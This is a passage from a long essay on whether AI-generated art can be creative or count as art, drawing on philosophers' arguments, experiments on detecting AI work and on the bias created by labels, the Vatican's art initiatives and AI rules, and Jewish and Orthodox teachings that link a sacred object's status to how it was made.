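Paul and Stokes also point to how people defend such judgements. Someone asked why they call a Jackson Pollock painting creative will probably talk about how he dripped and threw the paint. Paul and Stokes admit that none of their arguments is conclusive alone. If they are right, though, "creative" works like "sunburn", because a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Someone who calls a pattern of stones on a beach creative has to stop once they learn that waves arranged the stones. Leo's argument needed this kind of link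 between a thing and its origin, but Paul and Stokes argue for it only for the word "creative", not for "art".

In their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Paul and Stokes accept that programs already produce new and valuable things by processes that are plausibly surprising and spontaneous. They find that programs still lack agency, which they call perhaps "the final frontier".

In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue for dropping the agency requirement. They define creativity as the ability to keep producing new and valuable things non-randomly. A stated intention is good evidence of this ability, but so are repeated success and responding well to obstacles. They borrow the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan's example of a guitar tuned to a chord, whose strings harmonise when someone strums them. The harmony is not an accident, even though the guitar has no intentions.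 On this account, an image model may be creative, but the clumsy visitor still isn't. Calling the model creative would express approval of what it can do, without implying that it deserves credit.

That deals with the spilled paint well. Their evidence about how people talk is weaker. They found that the phrase "creative AI" became much more common in books from about 2017, but it can simply name software for creative work, and they concede that some writers may have used it to deny that AI is creative. Someone could also accept their account and still agree with Michaels, since a thing can be good at producing poems without meaning anything by them.

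### Agents that plan and revise

AI companies use "agent" to mean a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a plan and a command, and the program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next step, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

Suppose someone connects such an agent to an image generator and asks for a picture about winter and loss. The agent plans a bare cherry tree, rejects a result that shows blossom, regenerates part of the picture because the trunk is too close to the centre, and stops after sixty attempts. The artist of picture C did much the same, while the person who typed the prompt for picture B did much less. Gaut says that a creative agent acts with purpose, understands the field, judges when a rule applies and evaluates the work along the way. Judging by its behaviour,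 this agent does all four. It is less like the sea in the wave poem than the chatbots of a few years ago were.

Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, agree that an agent's cycle of making and evaluating closely resembles what psychologists describe in human creators. But they find that the agent has no interest of its own in the task, its underlying model does not learn from the experience, and it has no intentions. The lack of learning looks like an engineering problem, and researchers are working on it. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that the agent lacks intentions because each step is only the output of a probability model. That is a poor reason, because a painter intends the line she draws even though each movement of her hand is only the output of firing neurons. They also follow Searle in holding that only something capable of consciousness can have intentions,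 which makes whether a machine could have intentions as uncertain as whether it could have experiences. On Daniel Dennett's weaker view, a system has goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it will do, and today's agents easily qualify.

The first of the three is the most telling. In *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) observed that creative programs generally cannot explain why they create without referring back to their designers' goals. The agent moved the trunk because the picture looked static. This was a problem because the picture was supposed to be about loss, and the agent was making a picture about loss because someone asked it to. The same questions put to the painter of picture A would lead back to his brother's death. A painter working on commission also starts from someone else's request, but he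 accepts it for his own reasons, such as needing the money or wanting the reputation.

By this test, current agents have intentions about how to reach their goals, but the goals are given to them. Paul and Stokes could fairly say that this is not enough to deserve praise. This may change, since engineers could build systems that set their own goals. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone should want this, because such a system might choose tasks that are useless to people or escape human control.

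### AARON and Botto

Some artists have already presented programs as artists, though people still made some of the decisions. Harold Cohen worked on his drawing program AARON until his death in 2016, and its pictures appeared at the Tate and the Victoria and Albert Museum. Cohen wrote AARON's rules himself rather than having it learn from existing pictures. They included rules for how one shape hides another and, later, for how limbs join a body and how plants branch. The program needed no prompt and produced drawings he had not foreseen. For many years he coloured them by hand, and he spent years more working out rules that let the program choose colours. In 1995 he asked how AARON's work differed from real art, apart from its origin. The program determined where each line went, but it could not have tired of drawing plants and decided to stop.

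Botto, which the German artist Mario Klingemann and a team of software developers launched in 2021, is described as a "decentralised autonomous artist". Its software writes its own prompts, generates thousands of images and puts forward 350 each week. People who hold Botto's cryptocurrency tokens vote on them, the winner goes to auction, and the votes adjust what the software selects later. "Autonomous" here mostly means that no one person controls the result. But the software's selections are based on what voters liked, and voters also decide how the project develops, so the reasons for preferring one picture to another still come from people, though from many rather than one.

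### Whether people accept a robot as an artist

Philosophers who argue about agency often appeal to what people would ordinarily say, and Elzė Mikalonytė and Markus Kneer (2022) surveyed people to find out in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*. They recruited 693 people in the United States online and kept 511 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Each person read a short story in which a human or a robot with artificial intelligence either decided to make a picture or accidentally knocked over paint while cleaning. In one experiment the resulting painting was abstract, and in the other it was a fairly realistic landscape. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the painting was art, that an artist had made it, and that its maker had wanted, believed and intended to make a painting.

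People were about equally willing to call the robot's landscape and the human's landscape art. For the abstract picture, they slightly favoured the human, by a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary). They were far less willing to call the robot an artist, with a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations in both experiments. If the ratings followed a bell curve, nearly nine in ten people who read about a robot gave it a lower rating as an artist than the human's average.

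In the abstract version, people on average did not clearly agree that the robot intended to make a painting, even though the story said that it "decides to create a piece of art". The more desire, belief and intention people saw in a painter, human or robot, the more willing they were to call it an artist. These ratings were less closely tied to whether people called the painting art. So Paul and Stokes's view of artists is close to ordinary opinion, but many people seem not to share the assumption that every artwork has an artist. A separate survey, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also found that people who see more agency in a machine see more creativity in it, and that most participants called such machines tools.

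In a follow-up study of 888 people that included music, *The Folk Concept of Art*, Mikalonytė and Kneer (2023) varied whether someone had made the work intentionally, whether it had aesthetic value and whether institutions recognised it. They found that people required none of the three before calling something art. The study tested the concept of art and did not repeat the robot experiment, in which participants saw no pictures and the robot in the intentional abstract version only splashed paint on a canvas. People who read about an agent that rejected sixty attempts and gave its reasons might be readier to call it an artist.

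## What experiments show about telling the two apart and caring which is which

Mikalonytė and Kneer asked people about a robot's painting without showing them one, but most experiments on AI and art do show people the works. Some test whether people can tell which works a machine made, and others test whether people value a work differently when they believe a machine made it. People who can't tell the difference may still care about it, just as many people who can't tell a diamond from cut glass would be upset to learn that their ring is glass.

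### Telling pictures apart

The largest test of pictures began in autumn 2024, when the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists from the fifteenth century onwards and 26 that people had generated with AI, and asked readers which were which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human*. The average score was 60.6 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Someone who correctly identified one picture in five and guessed the rest would score about the same.

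Expertise helped only a little. People who called art their job or greatest passion scored 66.9 per cent, about what someone would score by recognising one picture in three and guessing the rest. People with almost no familiarity with art scored 59 per cent.

The test was hard because the blogger had left out AI pictures with garbled text or malformed hands. The participants were readers of one blog who enjoy this sort of puzzle, so the general public might do worse. Image models have also improved since 2024. But anyone who meets a suspicious picture in real life can enlarge it, look up the artist or ask where it came from.

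### Telling poems and stories apart

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known test of poems in 2024. In the part that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people who were not poetry experts read five poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the styles of other poets. They identified the source correctly 47.3 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they took 61 per cent of the machine's poems for human work and only 55 per cent of the real ones. They also rated the machine's poems higher, at 5.3 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale, perhaps partly because Chaucer and Eliot are much harder to follow on a first reading than an imitation by ChatGPT.

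Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested which writing readers prefer, not whether they can identify AI writing. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Commercial AI models got the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also tuned a version of ChatGPT on everything the author had published. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

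The researchers give their results as odds ratios, which count each preference twice here because a reader who picks one passage of a pair also rejects the other. The expert readers' ratio for the tuned model's writing quality is 1.87, which means they picked the AI passage 58 per cent of the time, not nearly twice as often as the human one. The table shows how often readers picked the AI passage in each case, as a percentage.

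| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted model, closeness to the author's style | Prompted model, quality | Tuned model, closeness to the author's style | Tuned model, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 expert readers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| 516 general readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The experts mostly rejected what the ordinary chatbots wrote, while the general readers slightly preferred it. After tuning, both groups preferred the chatbots' writing. The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the experts reached 0.41 on the quality of the prompted passages and the general readers 0.08, so one general reader's verdict on a passage was a very weak predictor of another's.

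The result is impressive but narrower than it sounds, because imitating a particular author suits a model tuned on all of that author's books, while the human writers had to leave their own voices behind. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related study with 28 expert and 131 lay judges, also concludes that tuning on good books can bring AI writing up to expert level. Neither study shows that a model could write a book in its own voice that readers would prefer to a new novel by Han Kang.

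Longer stories may also be easier to tell apart. *StoryScope* (2026) compares stories of about 5,000 words that people and five language models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. A program that sorted them by narrative choices alone still scored 93.9 out of 100 for accuracy after the researchers edited the stories to remove differences in style. The models' stories resembled one another, and the human ones were more unusual.

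### Telling music apart

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 people on pairs of songs, one by an independent musician and one that somebody had made with an AI service and posted online. When the songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one as the AI song were right 53 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were very similar, the figure rose to 66 per cent, which makes sense because similar songs have fewer other differences to distract the listener. These percentages exclude the 43 per cent of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better.

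Musical training helped much less in an experiment reported in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026). A composer trained a small model on melodies from 16 of his own songs. He then prepared 18 melodies, some by the model, some by the model with his revisions, and some entirely his own. The 71 listeners, all musically trained, had to say which of the three kinds each melody was, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They recognised 45.3 per cent of the composer's own melodies but did about as well as guessing on the rest, including the revised melodies, which resemble picture C.

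Software can often detect AI-generated music that people miss. According to *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a detector from the streaming company Deezer achieved 97.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over human and AI music, on a test that included the output of ten music generators. A competing commercial detector scored only 46.9 per cent and often labelled human music as AI-generated. So there may be a real difference in the sound that listeners don't notice, though it may only be a technical trace with no bearing on the music.

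### Why people think their favourites are human

After judging the 50 pictures on the blog, people named their favourite. They had judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap hardly changed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for how readily each person said "human" and how human each picture looked to people overall, and it was about the same whether the favourite was really human or AI-made.

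Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80 per cent of those believed a person had made it. Yet this group judged more accurately overall than any other opinion group, scoring 63.9 per cent.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person painted it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. The poetry experiment is slight evidence for the second explanation, because readers rated each poem before saying who wrote it, and each extra point raised the chance that they would say "human" by 11.5 percentage points. But they may already have suspected who wrote the poem while they were rating it.

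Chen and colleagues propose a way to test whether people think a picture is human-made because they like it, or like it because they think it is human-made. Earlier research found that people in a good mood rate their whole lives as more satisfying, unless someone points out what caused the mood. Researchers could therefore put people in a pleasant mood before they look at pictures, and remind half of them why they feel good. The reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and thinking it human-made if people infer a human maker from their own pleasure, but change little if the belief comes first.

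### What happens when only the label changes

To test whether beliefs about origin affect how people value a work, researchers keep the work the same and change what they say about it. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) showed 119 people 28 images and described a random half of them as AI-made. People rated images only 0.18 points lower on average under the AI label. The effect size was 0.51, which psychologists usually call moderate, but it compares the average drop with how much the drop varied from person to person. Ratings fell more for how expensive an image seemed (0.45 points) and how skilful it was (0.30 points).

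The largest body of evidence on writing comes from Raj, Berg and Seamans. In March 2023, they reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that telling readers about the use of AI had no meaningful effect on their ratings. By June 2024 they had run 16 experiments with 27,491 people, and *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports that disclosure consistently lowered ratings. The average fall was 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the AI in human terms, with a name and a picture, did not reliably reduce the fall.

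Two of their experiments are relevant to picture C. In one, reported in the study's *Online Appendix*, 665 people read a passage that the researchers attributed to a person, to an AI model, or to a person using an AI model. Attributing it to a person using AI lowered its appeal at least as much as attributing it to AI alone. The result held when 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human writers under the same three descriptions. A label that says only that an artist used AI could therefore lower the appeal of picture C as much as that of the picture made by typing five words.

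Not every experiment finds an effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude and told them that a human had written it, that an AI had, or nothing about its author. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. But the drop is about 4 per cent, not far from the 6.2 per cent in the larger study. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would have taken about 800 people per label, and the experiment had about 80. So it doesn't really conflict with the others.

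One study's clearest result concerned how much effort people thought a story had taken. They estimated about two and a half hours when it was presented as written by a human, and about six minutes when it was presented as an AI's. The longer they thought it had taken, the more they enjoyed it, even if they believed an AI had written it. A similar effect may explain why, as *Humans versus AI* recounts, people were less biased against machine-made art after watching videos of robots making it.

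*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested whether labelling passages as human or AI changes how people judge them. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and GPT-4's own versions of 30 of them. The 556 participants chose which of two passages better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech. They chose the AI passage 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, 47.8 per cent with true labels and 61.5 per cent with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore changed about one choice in seven. The labels had a larger effect on 13 language models, shifting their choices by 34.3 percentage points, presumably because the models had learned from what people write about AI.

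The human label named Queneau, so part of the effect may come from respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and got much the same result, but only with the language models as judges.

Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played 300 people piano pieces by composers such as Mozart and Ravel, along with AI pieces modelled on them. They labelled each kind sometimes "Human" and sometimes "AI". People imagined a story while listening to 57 per cent of the pieces they thought were human and 50 per cent of those they thought were AI. Whether a person or AI had actually composed the piece made no detectable difference. The effect may depend on the kind of music, however. In *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, an AI label lowered people's liking for classical excerpts but did not consistently lower it for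 electronic ones, where listeners may expect a machine.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Labeling a work as AI-made had a moderate effect on the meaning and creativity people saw in it, and a small effect on how much they liked it or were moved by it. The results varied a great deal between experiments. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the effect was weaker among younger people, and weaker in galleries and laboratories than online. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments describe the AI as an artist working on its own, which is not how most artists use it. People given that description may be reacting to the thought of machines replacing artists.

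### Why people value originals

In 2012, before image generators existed, George Newman and Paul Bloom published five experiments on a similar reaction, testing why people value an original artwork more than a perfect copy. Participants read about an object and an exact duplicate. Newman and Bloom varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate were made. They concluded that people value the original more because they see it as a unique creative performance, much as Dutton said they should, and because the artist physically touched it.

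The first reason would lower the value of picture B, whose maker performed almost nothing. The second reason favours the canvas of picture A over a scan of it. But it can't explain why people mark down a story or a piece of music labelled as AI-made, because no author touches the words of a printed story. It also wouldn't distinguish a generated picture from one an illustrator drew on a tablet.

People care about the origin of some things but not others. Koenfucius (2026), in *Art-ificial Intelligence?*, suspects that we wouldn't judge a wallpaper pattern or a car differently if a machine had designed it, yet he treasures his great-grandfather's carved walking stick. His suspicion seems right, and it counts against the idea that people simply dislike machines.

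### What these results can prove

When people can't tell two pictures apart, the pictures don't differ aesthetically for them, at least in how they look. This doesn't refute Leo's claim, just as a forged banknote still isn't money after a thousand shopkeepers have accepted it. But the blog's results seriously undermine the argument that AI art is always visibly soulless.

Even the aesthetic conclusion may be temporary. Nelson Goodman argued that knowing one of two paintings is a forgery already matters to how I should look at them, because I then know there may be a difference I can learn to see. Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers now look obviously wrong to many people, who have seen them side by side and know what to look for. People may get better at spotting AI pictures in the same way, though image generators are improving too.

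Successfully detecting AI-generated work would not show that it differs in kind from human art either. A program can learn to tell Monet's paintings from Renoir's, even though they are the same kind of thing.

Label experiments show that people care about a work's origin, but not whether they should. Many orchestras hold auditions behind a screen because seeing a player's sex or appearance could bias the jury. But a reader who loses interest in a memoir after learning that the author invented it isn't biased, because he has learned something relevant about the book. Both cases would look the same in a label experiment, since in both, people rate the same work lower after learning a fact about its maker.

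Horton and colleagues' participants rated the same images as less bright and less colourful when they thought AI had made them. No theory of art implies that a picture's brightness depends on who made it, so this looks like bias. It could also be a careless halo effect, in which people who dislike a picture rate it lower on every question. Haverals and Martin's result is similarly suspicious, because whether a passage sounds Cockney should depend on the words on the page.

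If Walton is right that how a work was made affects which of its features should stand out, a viewer who learns that picture B came from a prompt ought to revise some judgements of its skill, creativity and meaning. Being told that a work is AI-made affects judgements of meaning more than liking, and people tend to enjoy works more when they think more effort went into them. Both findings are some evidence of insight. But readers lowered their ratings about as much for human writers who used AI as for AI alone. They may have thought that any use of AI spoils a work, or they may have assumed that the writer did very little, since the researchers didn't tell them how much the writer had done.

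*Defending humankind*, which reports four experiments with 1,708 people, finds that people like the same artwork less when it is labeled as AI-made because they see it as less creative and so feel less awe. The effect was stronger in people who believe that only humans can be creative, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. This finding can't settle whether their response is prejudice, because people who hold that belief for good reasons would respond the same way.

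### An experiment to separate insight from bias

The best design would start from Wu and Holmes's, which varies the label and the true origin separately, and replace the one-word labels with short accounts of how a picture came about. Each person would see a picture of a winter tree and read one of four accounts:

1. A painter made it after his brother died.
2. Someone typed five words and kept the first result.
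3. An artist worked on it for weeks with an image model, rejecting hundreds of versions.
4. A commercial painter turned it out in ten minutes from a formula, for a calendar, while thinking about lunch.

The fourth account is the important addition because it keeps the human maker but removes nearly everything that Collingwood, Chiang and Cao think a maker should contribute. About 800 people would need to read each account, and some of them should be artists or critics.

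The questions would also be of two kinds. Some would be about things that origin can't affect, such as how bright the picture is or how many branches the tree has, and others about things it might affect, such as how much skill the picture shows and whether it is about a loss.

If people are responding with insight, they should judge brightness the same under all four accounts. They should judge skill and meaning differently, placing the artist who worked for weeks with AI close to the grieving painter, and the person who typed five words close to the calendar painter. If they are biased against machines, they should mark down both AI pictures about equally, excuse the calendar painter, and perhaps also find the AI pictures duller in colour.

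The first outcome would be awkward for Leo and for people who think origin is irrelevant. It would mean that people care how a picture was made, but that they distinguish careful from careless making and put some human and some machine work in each group. Someone who believes human and AI art differ in kind could reply that people draw the distinction in the wrong place, and no survey could show otherwise.

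## What religious bodies do to keep human art distinct

A religious body can draw a line between human and machine work by making a rule, and its members will then treat two identical objects differently. A survey can't settle where that line ought to fall. The Holy See has made very few such rules about pictures and texts. It mostly commissions artists and urges other people to act.

### The alliance and the Venice pavilions

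Near the end of the October address, Leo XIV proposed to "renew" the Church's alliance with artists and cultural bodies, for the sake of "safeguarding what is human". He was speaking to some thirty artists and curators, as Giuliano recounts in *Does the Church Need Artists?*, and he named no partners, budget or terms. "Renew" refers to Paul VI, who told artists in the Sistine Chapel in 1964 that the Church needed them. Giuliano points out that Paul VI also admitted the Church had imposed styles on artists while failing to explain the mysteries it wanted them to depict. That admission suggests judging the new alliance by whether artists who disagree with the pope about what is human can belong to it.

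In 2024 the Holy See put its pavilion for the Venice Biennale, an international exhibition of contemporary art, in the women's prison on the island of Giudecca. Leo told the artists that the aim was to let the prisoners teach visitors something about art. In 2025 the Holy See opened *Open Work*, a project by two architecture studios at an old religious complex in the city. The 2026 pavilion, *The Ear Is the Eye of the Soul*, used the same site and added a monastery garden, where visitors listened through headphones to music and poetry inspired by Hildegard of Bingen, a twelfth-century abbess and composer. The Holy See commissioned new work from 24 artists for it. In the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza Stampa di presentazione del Padiglione della Santa Sede* (2026), Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who heads the Vatican's department for culture and education, thanked an Italian bank,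 a Portuguese construction group and an art-services company for paying part of the cost.

La Biennale di Venezia's *Holy See* lists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst among the exhibitors. For *The Call*, they trained a choral model on the voices of British choirs. Hans Ulrich Obrist, one of the pavilion's two curators, had told them in a conversation published by Art Basel that their work was "a permanent inspiration". In the same year they turned a Düsseldorf museum into what Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026) calls a training ground for humans and AI to make music together. Whatever they used for Venice, the Holy See was willing to commission artists famous for working with AI, although the October address left no obvious room for them.

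Another piece in the garden is even harder to classify. The artists' group Soundwalk Collective built an instrument that turns wind, water, insects and the electrical activity of plants into a constantly changing composition. Nobody chooses its notes one by one. *Il Padiglione della Santa Sede “L’orecchio è l’occhio dell’anima”* (2026), from the Dicastery for Culture and Education, describes the instrument and then moves directly to Leo's 2025 remark about algorithms that repeat what works. The organisers evidently saw no conflict between the two. They probably regarded the instrument as the collective's work, as Hertzmann would, but then the distinction is between careful and careless uses of a machine, and picture C is on the same side as the garden.

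The dicastery also runs Conciliazione 5, a contemporary art space it opened near St Peter's in 2025. Its 2026 exhibition included a painting the British artist George Rouy made for the room.

### The triennale

The Catholic Universities Art Triennale is the measure that the Holy See has tied most closely to AI. Seven Catholic universities, in Rio de Janeiro, Santiago, Bogotá, Boston, Milan, Lisbon and Luanda, opened exhibitions between 27 August and 29 October 2026 under the title *Exercises in Empathy*, and a finale in Venice is due in 2027. Boston College's *Art Cut* reports 104 artists and 14 curators. The Dicastery for Culture and Education's *ARTCUT/ Catholic Universities Triennal* gives the purpose as deepening public debate on "safeguarding what is fundamentally human", and quotes Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI systems that simulate empathy. Tolentino called the triennale an act of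 hope to reaffirm human empathy when people are handing even emotional processes to algorithms, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Following Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, the Vatican Announces a New Art Triennial*.

The Holy See planned the triennale before Leo signed the encyclical, although the press presented it as an answer to that text. *Sound-based Holy See pavilion opens at Venice Biennale* (Harris, 2026) reported the plan on 7 May, eight days before the signing. Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Nuno Crespo appointed Chief Curator of the first Art Triennale* described a programme that would challenge artists to reflect on contemporary issues, so AI seems to have become the theme fairly late.

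Several artists in the Vatican's exhibition series died long before image models existed, including the painter Amadeo de Souza Cardoso in 1918 and the nun and printmaker Corita Kent in 1986. Photographs in *Vatican Exhibition Series Centers "Fundamentally Human" Art Over AI* (Nayyar, 2026) show a heart by Vanderlei Lopes from 2013 and a Julião Sarmento piece from 2019. In Milan, the organisers added "spiritual machines" to the title. Il Giornale's *In Cattolica l'empatia che accende le macchine* (2026) describes a work there called *Respiro* ("Breath"), which drips from a ceiling grate into a pool of blood on the floor while students walk past to their classes. That could well move people, but an exhibition of human art can't show visitors how it differs from machine output unless it gives them something to compare. The organisers could have hung a few generated pictures, labelled as such,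 in one of the seven cities and asked visitors how their experience changed. They also announced no rule about whether the artists could use AI.

### Labels, restraint and the rules of Vatican City

In January Leo XIV asked media companies to label anything that AI had generated or manipulated, so that people could distinguish it from "content created by humans". He added that journalists' and other creators' authorship and ownership of their work must be protected. The Church has no power over most of these companies. The distinction is also hard to apply to picture C, which was made with AI but also created by a human. A plain "AI" label would put it in the same category as picture B, and judging by the label experiments, people would be unlikely to take into account the weeks of work that went into it. Leo's request was mostly meant to stop deception, and a crude label may be good enough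 for that, but it would misclassify a good deal of human art.

In May, Pope Leo XIV committed the Church to helping schools teach people how AI works (Leo XIV, 2026, *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”*). The encyclical calls for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight, as Harris (2026) reports in *A modern Tower of Babel?*. Some translations use "fasting" where the encyclical asks for restraint in using AI. Catholics who fast don't think that food is bad, and they go back to eating afterwards.

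Leo has been stricter about his own office. He told a biographer in 2025 that he had refused to authorise an AI avatar of himself to answer people's questions. In February 2026 he told the priests of Rome not to have AI write their homilies, because a homily shares the preacher's faith. This is almost exactly the intentionalist's argument. It works better for a homily than for a cherry tree, because a congregation takes a homily to be somebody's testimony.

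Only Vatican City State, which the pope governs, has binding rules. Its guidelines on AI took effect in January 2025. They forbid uses that conflict with the pope's mission or harm human dignity, set up a five-member commission to oversee AI, and require the label "IA" on texts, music, pictures and broadcasts generated with AI there. They allow AI in the care of the state's heritage, where the Vatican was already using it. In November 2024 it launched an AI-generated version of St Peter's Basilica, built with Microsoft, and Harris notes that the project also revealed conservation problems in the building. The guidelines don't apply to the world's dioceses, where most Catholics see religious pictures.

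| Measure | What it does | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with artists | Exhorts, so far | Published partners, money and terms |
| Venice pavilions and Conciliazione 5 | Fund artists, including some known for using AI | Artists who get further church commissions as a result |
| Triennale | Funds exhibitions and some new work | Universities that keep commissioning after 2027, and visitors who can say what a generated work would have lacked |
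| January demands on labels and authorship | Exhort companies to inform audiences | Consistent labels, in Catholic media to begin with, that readers interpret correctly |
| Encyclical's call for restraint | Exhorts | Surveys of whether Catholics write and draw more for themselves |
| Vatican City State guidelines | Inform audiences and restrict some uses, in one small state | Regular checks of what its offices publish |

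### Scrolls that need a scribe

Jewish law ties an object's status to how it was made far more tightly than any Holy See statement on art does. Congregations read the Five Books of Moses aloud from a Torah scroll. A qualified scribe writes the scroll with a quill on parchment, copying from a correct text, and declares before he starts that he is writing for the sake of its holiness. He makes a similar declaration before writing each name of God. The scribe's piety is necessary but not sufficient, because a scroll missing even one of its 304,805 letters is unfit until somebody repairs it.

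A case in the Babylonian Talmud closely resembles the present dispute. A scribe told Rabbi Ammi that he had written the divine names in a customer's scroll without the proper intention. Nothing on the parchment showed it. Once he learned that the buyer had the scroll, Rabbi Ammi ruled that the scribe's word was enough to lose him his wages but not to invalidate the scroll. Another rabbi asked why the scribe should lose all his wages when only the names were at fault. Rabbi Ammi answered that a scroll is worth nothing if its divine names were written without that intention.

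Here two scrolls can match letter for letter, yet only one is a Torah scroll. They differ in kind but look the same, and nobody in the story finds this puzzling. The rabbis even considered whether the scribe could go over the names again with a pen, this time with the right intention. One objection was that a whole scroll corrected this way would look speckled.

In 2014 the Jewish Museum Berlin showed a robot writing a Torah. The German artists' group robotlab had programmed an industrial arm to write the Hebrew text with pen and ink on a paper roll about eighty metres long, at roughly the pace of a human hand. Working up to ten hours a day, it needed about three months, compared with about a year for a scribe. Rabbi Reuven Yaacobov, a scribe, demonstrated his own work for visitors and explained that a holy scroll needs a quill, parchment and the prayers he says as he writes. The paper alone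 would have disqualified the robot's scroll, but a robot using parchment and a quill would also have failed because it lacks the required intention.

A scribe could make the declaration himself and then switch on a robot to do the writing. Whether that would be enough is close to the question of whether typing a prompt can make someone the author of picture B, and Jewish authorities have argued about a similar question over matzah since the nineteenth century. People have to make the matzah for the Passover Seder for the sake of the commandment. When bakers in central Europe began using machines to roll the dough, Rabbi Solomon Kluger of Brody objected in 1859, partly because a machine can't intend anything. Rabbi Joseph Saul Nathanson of Lemberg defended the machines. Those who accept machine matzah for the Seder generally rely on the worker who starts the machine and states the purpose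 aloud, while many observant Jews still insist on matzah made by hand.

With scrolls most authorities are stricter, because the law requires someone to write, and pressing a switch bears little resemblance to writing. Rabbi Yitzchak Abadi has defended texts that a person prints by hand through a silk screen, with the right intention throughout, but other prominent rabbis have rejected them. The law excludes machines only from the writing, and scribes use computers to check finished scrolls for mistakes, which software does better than people.

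Catholic teaching on the Eucharist may help to explain why a pope would find it natural to put an ontological difference before an aesthetic one. In that teaching, bread that a priest consecrates at Mass becomes the body of Christ, though it looks and tastes the same. Machines bake most of the wafers, and this doesn't affect the consecration, which requires a priest who intends to do what the Church does.

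These cases show that a purely ontological difference is coherent and that whole communities can live by one. They don't show that art works this way, because recognised law governs a Torah scroll, as it does a banknote, but not a painting. The scroll also supports Goodman's view of words, because someone can study the same Torah from a printed book or an invalid scroll, and only the object's fitness for the ritual reading changes. By that reasoning, the model's four lines about winter could be the same poem as the widower's and still be the wrong thing to read at his wife's funeral.

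### Icons

Orthodox Christians pray before printed icons of Christ and the saints as well as painted ones, whereas Jews require a Torah scroll to be handwritten. Printed icons hang in Orthodox homes and churches worldwide, and people kiss them and light candles in front of them. The reason goes back to the Second Council of Nicaea, which held in 787 that honour shown to an image passes to the person it depicts. On that account, what matters is whom the icon shows and whether it shows them in the form the Church recognises. In 2008 the Russian Orthodox Church Outside Russia recognised a print mounted on wood, kept in Hawaii, as a wonder-working icon.

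The painter also matters. A Russian church council of 1551 required icon painters to be humble and devout, to follow the old models and not to invent. In *‘Art’ificial Intelligence* (National Catholic Register, 2024), Kathleen Carr, president of the Catholic Art Institute, says that the earliest icon painters prepared by fasting and prayer. But these are expectations of the painter, and an icon by a lazy painter is still an icon. When factories began printing icons cheaply on tin, a committee under Tsar Nicholas II tried to have them banned, largely to protect the villages that lived by painting icons, but had no lasting success.

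No council with anything like Nicaea's authority has ruled on AI-generated icons, so any answer has to be inferred from the older reasons. A generated icon that gives a saint the wrong face or six fingers fails as a wrongly painted one would. If the picture is correct, the argument from Nicaea gives little reason to refuse it. The best reason is probably that, unlike a print, it doesn't reproduce an icon that somebody painted and the Church accepted. An icon painter can trace his model back through other painters, whereas a generated face blends pictures that may include actors and strangers. A parish worried about this could have a painter correct the picture or use a print instead.

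The tradition also honours images that it says no human hand made, above all the cloth on which Christ is said to have left the imprint of his face. The story weakens any argument that a sacred image needs a human artist, but it doesn't support using image models to make one, since believers hold that Christ made the imprint himself.

### Islam, Protestants and Latter-day Saints

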